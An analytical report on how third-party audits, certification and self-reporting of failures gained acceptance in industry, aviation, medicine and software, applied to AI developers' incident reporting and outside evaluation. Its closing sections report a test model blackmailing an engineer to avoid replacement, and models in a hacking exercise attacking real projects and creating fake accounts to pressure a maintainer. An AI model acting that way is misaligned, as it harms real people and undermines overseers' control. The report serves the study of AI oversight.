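The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in Geneva writes the standards but does not issue certificates (ISO 2017). Firms hire registrars to certify them, including testing companies, accounting firms, trade groups and government laboratories. A national agency accredits the registrars. In the 1990s, certification took from nine months to over two years and cost a firm $187,000 on average at 1996 prices. A certificate typically lasts three years, with regular audits during that time.

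### From British suppliers to the rest of the world

ISO based the ISO 9000 standards on BS 5750, which the British Standards Institution had published in 1979. The early push came from the defence, energy and telecommunications equipment industries, where the state was often the customer, the producer or both. About 6,000 British firms already had BS 5750 certificates when registrars issued the first ISO 9000 certificates in 1987. The European Community then adopted ISO 9000 in preparation for the single market of 1992, and some of its directives required certification.

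Large companies also began to ask for certification. In a 1991 survey of the Netherlands, Germany, Greece, Spain and Switzerland, more than half of large firms required certified supplies. By the mid-1990s, the American defence and energy departments and NASA had decided to accept ISO certification for their suppliers.

| Date | World total | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| September 1993 | 46,571 certificates | 28,096 (60%) |
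| December 1998 | 271,847 certificates | 58,963 (22%) |
| December 2003 | over 560,000 sites | |
| 2024 | 1,474,118 certificates at 2,321,640 sites | |

The rows are only roughly comparable. According to the CQI, a British institute for quality professionals, the survey changed in 2018 what it counts, and certification bodies take part voluntarily. Kline's *ISO 9001 Certification Number* attributes an apparent fall of 428,000 certificates in 2023 to China's certification body not reporting any data. The totals also don't show what share of firms have a certificate, so we can't identify a tipping point from them.

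A single customer can make certification worthwhile. Suppose a factory earns $80,000 a year in profit from a buyer that announces it will only use certified suppliers. A certificate lasts three years, so keeping the buyer is worth $240,000, more than the average cost of certification. The factory should seek certification even if none of its rivals has it, so its threshold, in Granovetter's sense, is zero.

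A firm seeking ISO 9000 certification can also say, as the wartime contractors could, that its customer insisted. This may be why the history of ISO 9000 shows so little sign that certification raised suspicion. Because so many early adopters were responding to somebody else's demand, that history is also weak evidence about *D(0)*, the suspicion that falls on a firm that volunteers first.

Guler and colleagues used certificate counts from 85 countries between 1993 and 1998 to test which pressures spread certification. Countries gained more certificates when government spending made up a larger share of the economy and when foreign multinationals had invested more there. They also gained more when their main trading partners had many certificates, and when their competitors, the countries that traded in the same kinds of goods, had many. By these estimates, if every other country had 10%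 more certificates, a country's own count would be about 7% higher because of its trading partners and a little over 1% higher because of its competitors.

That suggests customers mattered more than rivals, but firms also learn from their trading partners and copy them, and Guler and colleagues say these influences are hard to separate. Their measure of government demand is also crude because it includes spending on schools and hospitals. The effects of government spending and of competitors lost statistical significance in one of three alternative analyses.

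Corbett (2006), in *Global Diffusion of ISO 9000 Certification Through Supply Chains*, looked for the same process in a survey of more than 5,000 firms in nine countries. The results fit the view that European companies got certified first and then required certification from their suppliers, including those abroad, and that it later spread to firms that did not export to Europe. For example, a Brazilian parts maker might get certified to keep a German carmaker's business, then ask its own steel supplier to do the same and advertise its certificate to Brazilian customers whose other suppliers had none.

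### Better management or better advertising?

In a 2006 study of American factories, Ann Terlaak and Andrew King found that factories grew faster after certification. Improvements in the factories' operations didn't account for the growth, which was greater where buyers had more trouble learning about suppliers. We would expect this if the certificate worked mainly as a favourable signal.

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared certified companies in California with similar uncertified ones, in a sample of nearly 1,000 companies. The certified companies were far less likely to go out of business. Among the survivors, sales, employment and average pay grew faster at certified companies. Injury rates fell slightly, though the total cost of injuries did not.

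Matching companies on their records can't remove every difference between them. Managers who expect to expand have more reason to pay for a certificate, so some of the growth might have happened anyway. If certificates mostly bring in orders, some of those orders would otherwise have gone to uncertified rivals, and that part of the gain would disappear once every supplier had a certificate.

*A signalling framework for drivers of ISO 9000 certification* (Mangiarotti and Riillo, 2013) found that certification signalled quality on the international market for manufacturers in Luxembourg but not for service companies. Guler and colleagues cite earlier studies in which buyers did not think certified firms' products were better and customers were no more satisfied.

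### What happens when everyone has one

A certificate distinguishes good suppliers from bad ones only if the bad ones find it too expensive. Suppose half of all suppliers are well run and could get certified for $100,000, because they already keep most of the required records. The other half are badly run and would have to spend $300,000. If a certificate brings in business worth $200,000, only the well-run suppliers will get one, and buyers can rely on it. Buyers then start to insist on it, which raises its value to $400,000. Now the badly run suppliers get certified as well, and the chance that a certified supplier is well run falls to 50%, the same as for suppliers overall.

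Buyers lose a signal, but they gain better suppliers if the badly run ones spend their $300,000 fixing their factories. If the money instead goes to ceremonial adoption, such as writing a manual that staff consult only before the auditor's visit, buyers gain nothing.

Studies of other practices suggest that ceremonial adoption becomes more common as a practice spreads. In 1983, Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker published a study of how American cities adopted civil service rules, which replaced political patronage with competitive examinations. Cities adopted the rules quickly where the state required them and slowly elsewhere. Among cities that were free to choose, a city's own characteristics at first predicted whether it would adopt the rules, which suggests that early adopters had problems the rules could help with. Later, those characteristics no longer predicted adoption, because people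 had come to expect a properly governed city to have such rules. If sound and troubled firms similarly came to adopt audits at the same rate, the ratio in Bayes' rule would be one, and having an audit would reveal nothing about whether a firm was sound.

In 1997, James Westphal, Ranjay Gulati and Stephen Shortell found a similar change among more than 2,700 American hospitals adopting total quality management, a programme for finding and fixing faults in everyday work. Early adopters tailored the programme to their own needs and became more efficient. Later ones tended to take the standard version and gained legitimacy instead, meaning others accepted them as properly run.

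Poor motives don't necessarily make a practice useless, though. A city that introduces exams only to look respectable still ends up with clerks who have passed them, while a quality manual is easier to ignore. How much a late adopter changes therefore depends on what the practice requires and whether anyone checks.

### The chemical industry's promise

In 1989 the trade association of American chemical manufacturers began Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes for its members. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, describes it as a response to the public's poor opinion of the industry. Nash, who studied such codes in several industries, observes that they have emerged only in industries that citizens and governments distrust or consider unsafe. People already thought chemical companies were dangerous, so a company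 had little reason to worry that joining would make it look that way.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, checked whether members became cleaner, using the emissions that factories must report to the federal government. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and may have improved more slowly. They also tended to pollute more than other firms in the same line of business. A buyer who knew this should have treated membership as a slightly bad sign, even though the association presented it as a good one.

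The comparison can't establish that Responsible Care made firms pollute more, since pollution at the firms that joined may already have been following a different trend. It could also miss a benefit if non-members cut their pollution to match the new codes. But firms could join without outside checks on their factories, and the programme had no penalties for members that did nothing. King and Lenox concluded that "effective industry self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions".

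Lenox discusses three weaknesses of such programmes. The worst polluters may be the keenest to join, members may neglect their promises after joining, and firms that never join still benefit from the industry's better reputation. Inspections and the threat of expulsion would help with the first two but not the third. By 2002 the association had replaced its codes with a new management system. An association official quoted in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) said it had also added a compulsory security programme with outside verification.

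ISO 14001, the environmental counterpart of ISO 9001, had outside auditors from the start. *A Review of the Impact of ISO 9000 and ISO 14000 Certifications* traces it to the success of ISO 9000 and to another British standard, BS 7750. It covers how a firm manages its effects on the environment, as ISO 9001 does for quality, and sets no limit on emissions. There were 676,232 ISO 14001 certificates in 2024.

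King, Lenox and Terlaak (2005), in *The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions*, found that American factories were more likely to seek this certificate when their buyers were distant or foreign and could not easily see how the factories were run. The certificate showed those buyers that a factory had a system for managing its environmental effects, but not that it polluted less than its competitors. Similarly, an auditor could confirm that an AI company follows its own safety procedures, which would be useful to know but would not establish that its models are safe.

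### Who pays the auditor?

Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat measured results directly. Since 1996, plants likely to pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator, with readings of their air and water pollution. A plant that failed to submit one could lose its electricity and water. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, much as firms seeking ISO certificates do.

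The scheme required auditors to be qualified and to renew their licence every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator ban auditors who filed false reports. But plants could shop around for a lenient auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. At that price, some auditors can't have been taking all the readings they reported.

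The researchers and the regulator ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. They randomly chose 233 plants for a new system and left the rest with the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
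- Engineers from independent colleges revisited a random 20% of the sites, usually within a couple of weeks, and took the same readings again. The visits were unannounced, although auditors knew they might happen.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

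Near the end of the second year, the engineers also visited a sample of plants under the old system, whose auditors did not know that anyone would check. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for particulates (soot and dust) from boiler chimneys, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Auditors had put 73% of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, while the engineers found only 19% there. A reading just under the limit was convenient to invent because it kept the plant out of trouble and looked less suspicious than a very low one.

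The new system made the reports much more accurate, as the readings for all the pollutants together show.

| Readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the engineers | 56% | 62% |
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

These figures also show how much a regulator could learn from a pass. Under the old system, auditors passed 85% of readings, but only 56% were within the limit, so at most 66% of passes could have been correct. Under the new system, the maximum was 92%.

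Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year, and they reported more pollution at plants under the new rules. This makes it unlikely that the researchers had simply attracted more honest auditors. Some false reporting continued under the new system. Auditors placed 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, while the engineers found 14% in that range.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. When the researchers measured emissions about six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at these plants than at those under the old system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference, and limiting their influence cuts the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

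The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the plants that cleaned up were mostly those far above it. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for these plants. It had cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten during the year before the experiment, so a truthful report of very high pollution was a serious threat to a plant. Plants would have had less reason to care about accurate audits if the regulator had never acted on what it knew.

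Every plant in the new system got all the reforms at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay, which suggests that the bonuses helped. The reforms probably depend on each other. Central payment would achieve little if plants could still pick a lenient auditor, and a randomly chosen auditor could still take a bribe if nobody repeated the readings. An AI developer that chooses and pays its own evaluator gives that evaluator a similar reason to be lenient, though an evaluator with other sources of income and a reputation to protect has more to lose than a small audit firm in Gujarat.

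Before the experiment, audits in Gujarat were legally required and widely distrusted. Plants, auditors and officials told the researchers that the audit reports were unreliable, and the regulator gave the reports little more than a formal review. Most eligible plants still submitted them because a plant could be closed for refusing. The regulator changed the system in 2015, and according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, its new guidelines require auditors to be assigned at random.

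## How did reporting one's own failures become acceptable in other fields?

A firm that reports its own failure discloses bad news, unlike one that hires an auditor, who may find the firm sound. Aviation, medicine and software security each found ways to get such reports, mostly without having to wait for reporting to become common.

### Pilots who did not trust the regulator

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control as they approached Dulles Airport near Washington. They descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain (NASA, 2021). The United pilots told their company, which warned its other pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

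The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975 and promised not to punish most people who used it. Reynard, in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, says that pilots and others in aviation still had misgivings about giving such information to the agency that enforced the rules. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which had no power to punish anyone, to collect the reports instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976. Reynard, who later directed it, and the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describe how it handles a report:

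1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else sends NASA an account of what happened. A detachable strip on the form holds the sender's name and contact details.
2. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached. These reports get no protection.
3. Expert analysts read the other reports and may telephone the senders with questions.
4. NASA stamps the strip, returns it to the sender and keeps no copy. It also deletes the names of other people and of companies from the report.
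5. NASA warns the FAA and others about urgent hazards, and publishes what it learns.

The sender gets two kinds of immunity. First, the FAA cannot use the report, or anything derived from it, to punish anyone. Second, if the FAA learns of the violation from another source, it may record the violation but will not fine the sender or suspend their licence. This second immunity applies only if the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime, accident or lack of competence, the sender had no violations in the previous five years, and they filed the report within ten days. For example, a pilot whom a controller reports for straying into restricted airspace can keep her licence by producing the stamped strip.

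Reynard considers the first kind of immunity essential but thinks a reporting system might work without the second. The FAA narrowed the second kind in 1979 after a dispute, and in his view the original, more generous version would eventually have caused the programme to fail.

The FAA's rules describe filing a report as "indicative of a constructive attitude". The regulator has thus announced in advance that it will treat a report as a favourable signal, however many other people file one.

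NASA's reporting system for aviation safety received 1,464 reports in its first quarter of operation, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. It received 106,087 in 2023, and the total had passed 2.3 million by the time of NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). So hundreds of reports a month were coming in before the practice could have become normal. This makes sense if reputation was the obstacle, because outsiders could not think less of a pilot they were unable to identify.

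The growth in reports is harder to interpret. AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* quotes NASA's positive interpretation of the 2023 figure, which was 52% higher than in 2020, when the pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet. NASA's *ASRS* also warns that voluntary reports are not a representative sample of what goes wrong. The numbers show that people in aviation trust the system enough to use it, but not whether flying became safer.

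An AI company reporting an incident is more like an airline than a pilot. The FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2024) sets out a separate scheme for companies. To use it, an airline that discovers it has broken a rule must tell the FAA within 24 hours, before the agency finds out by other means. The airline must also stop the violation at once, agree on a lasting fix and later check that the fix worked. If the violation was neither reckless nor intentional and raises no doubt about the airline's competence, the FAA takes no action against it.

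Under this scheme, the regulator knows the airline's name, but the records are protected from public release, so customers and rivals can't think worse of the airline because of them. Disclosure is still risky, because the FAA may use the contents of a rejected report as evidence against the airline.

### The hospital units with more errors

In the early 1990s, Amy Edmondson, a Harvard researcher, joined a study of medication errors in eight hospital units. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) reports that detected error rates were higher in units whose members thought more highly of their nurse manager and their unit, even after allowing for how ill the patients were. Edmondson had expected well-led units to have fewer errors.

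Another researcher, who had not seen the error rates or the survey answers, then spent a couple of days in each unit. He found that staff in some units discussed mistakes openly and staff in others kept quiet. According to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001), a nurse in one of the harsher units said that after a mistake she "was made to feel like a two-year-old". Managers in the open units talked about their own mistakes. Edmondson concluded that the detected error rate depends on how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them. Where errors have serious consequences, willingness to report may affect the detected rate more than the number of errors does.

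Eight units are too few to establish how common this pattern is, but the underlying problem can arise anywhere. Suppose one unit makes 40 errors a month and reports 30 of them, while another makes 60 and reports 12. A patient who saw only the reports would choose the second unit, which is more dangerous. If the hospital's directors punished the first unit for its 30 reported errors, it would probably report fewer the next month without making fewer.

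A hospital can avoid this mistake by estimating what share of errors each unit reports. Reviewers could look for errors in a random sample of patient records, then check how many of them the staff had reported. If staff had reported 75% in the first unit and 20% in the second, dividing each unit's reports by its share would recover the true figures of 40 and 60. The engineers who repeated the auditors' pollution readings in Gujarat provided a similar check.

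Telling a patient about an error is riskier than telling a colleague, because the patient may sue. Since 2001, the University of Michigan Health System has told patients about medical errors and offered them compensation. *Liability Claims and Costs*, by Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, compares claims from before and after the change, using records from 1995 to 2007.

| Measure | Before | After |
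|---|---|---|
| New claims a month, per 100,000 patient encounters | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits a month, per 100,000 patient encounters | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to settle a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |

Average monthly spending on liability also fell by about 59%. However, Kachalia and colleagues say their study can't show that the policy caused these changes, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in the later years. The study is stronger evidence that a hospital can admit errors without causing a large increase in claims than that admitting them saves money.

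Michigan did not give its doctors anonymity towards the patient or legal immunity. But the health system often took legal responsibility itself and had its own insurance company, so individual doctors had less to fear and there was no outside insurer to object. Patients might already have suspected that something had gone wrong, in which case silence would have looked like a cover-up. The hospital could also soften the bad news by offering money. The study counted claims and costs, however, so it doesn't show whether patients thought the hospital more or less competent afterwards.

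### Paying strangers to find flaws

Software companies used to threaten people who found security flaws in their products. In 2005, Cisco went to court after the researcher Michael Lynn demonstrated a weakness in its routers at a conference. In 2008, Boston's transit authority obtained a court order to stop three students from presenting flaws in its fare cards. Such threats left the flaws in place and discouraged other researchers from coming forward.

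Many companies later adopted vulnerability disclosure policies, in which they explain how to report a flaw and usually promise not to sue people who follow the rules. Some also offer bug bounties, which are payments for reports. Netscape, which made an early web browser, offered one in 1995. Mozilla followed in 2004 and Google in 2010. Microsoft had long thanked researchers in its security bulletins, but it did not start paying them for flaws until June 2013, when it offered up to $100,000 for a new way around the defences built into Windows.

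The Pentagon opened its first bug bounty in April 2016. In less than a month, more than 1,400 people registered to test some of its public websites and found 138 valid flaws. The programme cost about $150,000. Ash Carter, the defence secretary, said hiring an outside firm for similar work would have cost more than $1 million. Later that year the department published a permanent policy for reporting flaws, and in September 2020 the federal cybersecurity agency ordered civilian agencies to publish policies of their own.

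The evidence on how these announcements affected reputations is only indirect. The Pentagon soon ran similar programmes for the Army and the Air Force, which suggests the first had not embarrassed it, though officials may have been reluctant to criticise their own project. In 2007, Rahul Telang and Sunil Wattal found that software companies' shares fell by about 0.6% on average when someone announced a flaw in their products, and by more if no fix was ready. But their study measured reactions to particular flaws, and opening a bug bounty does not itself reveal one.

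The Bayesian account of adverse signals may explain why opening a bug bounty need not make a company look bad. Customers who know anything about software assume that every large program contains undiscovered flaws. If they already put the chance at nearly 100%, a bounty can't raise it much, and they learn only that the company is looking. Companies also had little hope of keeping flaws secret once outsiders were searching for them, and a company that published a flaw with its fix could at least appear competent at repairs. Microsoft and the Pentagon had the further advantage of following respected organisations, and after the federal order, agencies no longer had to explain why they wanted a policy.

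### What AI companies must report, and to whom

Laws now require large AI developers to report some of their failures. The table draws on a summary by METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

| Law | Who receives the report | Usual deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Starts January 2027 |
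| Illinois's SB 315 | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours | Reporting starts January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, under its code of practice | European AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | In force |

The three state laws set a 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They are similar partly because New York rewrote its law to follow California's, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains.

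AI incident reporting is compulsory, at least for the worst cases. A large developer in California that fails to report one faces a fine of up to $1 million, so a company that files a report can say it had no choice, like the wartime contractors who handed over their costs. But the duty is narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and the same condition applies to unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count without such harm. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that early hacks by AI systems fell outside the law.

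Companies mostly decide for themselves whether to report near misses. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, argues that voluntary channels are generally better than formal reporting for such events. Reynard would partly agree, since he thought compulsory schemes bring in more reports but shallower ones. But the United crew reported its near miss through a voluntary channel, and the information never reached TWA. A voluntary scheme for AI would be more useful if the warnings went to every developer, including those outside the Forum.

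AI companies also have some confidentiality. The California Legislature's *CA SB53* exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, so a customer cannot use that law to read one. But the state may pass reports to the governor, legislators and other agencies. When it does, officials must strongly consider risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. Nobody removes the company's name from a report, as happens with pilots' reports, and doing so might achieve little. Thousands of pilots could have made the same mistake, but so few companies train frontier models that a description of the model might be enough to identify its developer.

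The clearest gap is immunity. METR lists penalties for developers that fail to report, but no waiver like the one airlines can get for reporting a problem promptly and fixing it. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes legal safe harbours so that taking part in a reporting scheme would not expose a developer to liability. Without such protection, a company's lawyers have good reason to read the definition of a reportable incident narrowly. But if a safe harbour is too generous, a company might use a report to escape responsibility for harm it could easily have prevented. The FAA deals with this by excluding reckless and intentional violations and requiring airlines to fix the problem.

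AI companies also lack a neutral intermediary like NASA. California comes closest, because its emergency office receives the reports while the attorney general brings cases, but the two can share information. The European AI Office both receives reports and enforces the rules, the arrangement American pilots distrusted in 1975. Developers may be less nervous than pilots because they have large legal departments, or more nervous because a single report could affect a business worth billions.

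Comparison with peers is difficult too. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), people working on AI still had no agreed definition of an "incident" in July 2025. Its own working definition includes near misses, unlike most of the legal reporting duties. The Future of Life Institute (2025), comparing companies' practices, recorded OpenAI's description of its formal incident response plans but found no information about a framework for reporting serious incidents at Google DeepMind. If one developer counts every time an agent deletes the wrong file and another counts only disasters, their totals can't be used to judge which is safer.

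Starting in 2027, California's emergency office must publish a yearly summary of incidents without naming the companies. This might help customers see a developer's failures as ordinary if the summary includes enough cases. A summary of only two or three would make each look exceptional, and reporters would probably try to identify the companies. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on putting SB 53 into practice, says that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

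Red-team disclosure is more compulsory, and it is public. The state laws require large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, including the results of their catastrophic risk assessments. Publishing such a report therefore no longer suggests that a developer is unusually worried. Informed readers also expect testers to find some way to make any model misbehave, just as they expect any software to have flaws.

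But Edmondson's problem remains. Suppose one developer reports 30 ways around its safeguards and another reports 12. The first may have weaker safeguards, or it may have hired better testers and given them longer. To tell which, a reader would need to know who did the testing, how much time and access they had, and how many of the workarounds the developer blocked before release.

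## Have AI companies paid a price for going first?

AI companies that let outsiders test their models, or that publish their own failures, have had plenty of bad publicity, nearly all of it about what the tests found. It is much harder to find anyone arguing, as in Hanson's example, that a company must have a problem because it asked for a check. Most of the evidence is about Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, so it may not apply to less famous developers.

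### Objections from 2023

In 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an American government agency, invited comments on how to hold AI companies accountable. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024) summarises the arguments the agency received against compulsory audits. A human resources trade group warned that audits of AI used in employment might "deepen mistrust in such systems". The group was worried about the reputation of the technology, not of any one firm. It was also objecting to a rule that would cover everyone, so being audited could not make a particular firm look guilty.

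Other objections were more practical. The US Chamber of Commerce's technology centre estimated that an audit would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, an association of health insurers called outside audits an immature way to detect bias, and TechNet, which represents technology companies, said requiring them would be premature. Protofect, another commenter, said companies had few incentives to hire outside auditors unless the law or their customers required it. If so, *D(0)* could be zero, because people would neither punish nor reward a company that volunteered. But NTIA was writing about compulsory audits, so a company that worried about how volunteering would look had little reason to mention it.

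### When only one company publishes

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a long report on its behaviour in tests. In one fictional scenario, Claude worked as a company's assistant and read emails showing that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It often threatened to reveal the affair. Many news organisations ran headlines about an AI that resorted to blackmail.

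Rivals had published less that spring. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before its model card, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Both companies also drew criticism, and in August 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. But a late document makes a less dramatic news story than an AI that blackmails people. In June 2025, Anthropic ran similar scenarios on 16 models from several developers, and models from Google and OpenAI also resorted to blackmail. Someone who had read only the May headlines might have thought Claude was unusual because Anthropic was the company that had published the test.

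A developer can lose by going first even if nobody treats its decision to publish as a bad sign. Suppose five developers each have ten serious flaws in their models, and the public assumes that each has four. The first to publish all ten looks much worse than its rivals until they publish theirs too. This risk could keep an industry silent, just as the fear of sending a bad signal could, but the damage begins only when the developer publishes its results, rather than when it announces the test. The first developer loses less if the public infers that its rivals probably have about ten flaws as well, although the whole industry then looks worse.

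### The British hacking test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise in which models had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Some of them acted against real people instead. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). The maintainer did not accept the code, and AISI found no real-world harm. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the models ran without their usual cyber safeguards.

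Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organisations in 122 runs with several models. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. AISI counted ten runs with such actions in all, so apparently one of the 79 runs with other models included any.

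The press drew different lessons. Arghire's (2026) trade press article, *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, names the model in its headline, which encourages readers to think that Anthropic has a problem. The headline of Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) names no company, and someone who saw only that headline might become more afraid of AI in general.

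Both reactions have some basis. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other companies behaved similarly.

The test included models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. If readers thought worse of Anthropic than of OpenAI afterwards, being tested can't be the reason. But a developer whose models were not tested could not appear in the count, however its models would have behaved.

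On 30 July, Anthropic also disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during its own hacking exercises, because a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet. It had found these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a fourth case was discovered in August, while staff were assembling transcripts to share with METR. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

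Just preparing for an outside evaluator raised Anthropic's count from three incidents to four. As with Edmondson's hospital units, a higher count may only reflect a more thorough search.

Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, later criticised Anthropic over these incidents, but not for disclosing them. He objected that the company had blamed the misconfiguration rather than the model's goals in a letter to Congress, which it later walked back. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists this among nine criticisms Calvin made in October. Others included huge spending on computing power, a weaker safety policy and a draft bill that would have overridden some state laws. None of the nine was about letting outsiders examine the company.

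### What METR's reviews revealed

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models. The trade publication SiliconANGLE put the bad news in its headline, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through failings the company had disclosed, including training a model directly on misaligned behaviour by mistake and leaving unrestricted agents unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. He could not have written a similar list about a company that had kept its mistakes private.

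METR then reviewed the fuller, internal version. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could have known.

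Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any of it. It did neither, although it already knew that METR might be critical. In May, METR (2026) had found that part of the previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and Anthropic was expected to revise it.

On 5 November METR published two more assessments, based on about 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's data and staff. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down. An Associated Press headline combined the two facts: *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section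 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) added that the company might already have crossed one of its own early warning thresholds.

The access also exposed a difference between Anthropic's public and private reporting. In the public risk report, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that in the private version, Anthropic called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public wording is technically consistent with that figure, but "about two" would have been more informative.

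On 27 November, the UK House of Commons committee that covers business and science asked Anthropic for an unredacted copy of METR's assessment. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, saying that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. She accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day under the same title that her reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition before public safety. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

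Anthropic would have avoided the awkward headlines and the letters if it had kept METR out. A manager at another company who fears what auditors will find could reasonably cite this as a reason not to invite any. But Byrne objected to the secrecy that remained, not to the assessment.

### Suspicion of the offer itself

On 12 September, Amodei announced in an essay that Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, so people could react to the check before knowing its results.

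Four days later, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answered "No" and called the suggestion "so suspicious that it looks like an attempt to evade oversight". This newsletter post is the clearest example of someone thinking worse of an AI company because it volunteered for a check. Gyges argued that METR had too few staff, that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had, and that METR had close social ties to AI companies, including some employees who work in the same building.

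However, Gyges suspected Anthropic of choosing a weak auditor, not of wanting an audit because it was hiding a problem. The post resembles Rasmusen's theory of contracts, in which readers reject a helpful-looking clause because it might be a trick. A company could answer Gyges's objection by hiring a stronger and more independent auditor, even if no rival had one. A better auditor would do much less to reassure people who thought the company wanted an audit because something had gone wrong.

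In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) complained that telling the public about AI risks gets Anthropic accused of hype, "doomerism" or regulatory capture. The last accusation is that a company wants strict rules because they would hold back its competitors. Critics who make any of these accusations usually suspect the company of exaggerating danger, whereas an adverse signal would make them suspect it of hiding danger. Amodei also has an interest in presenting hostility to his company as a result of its honesty.

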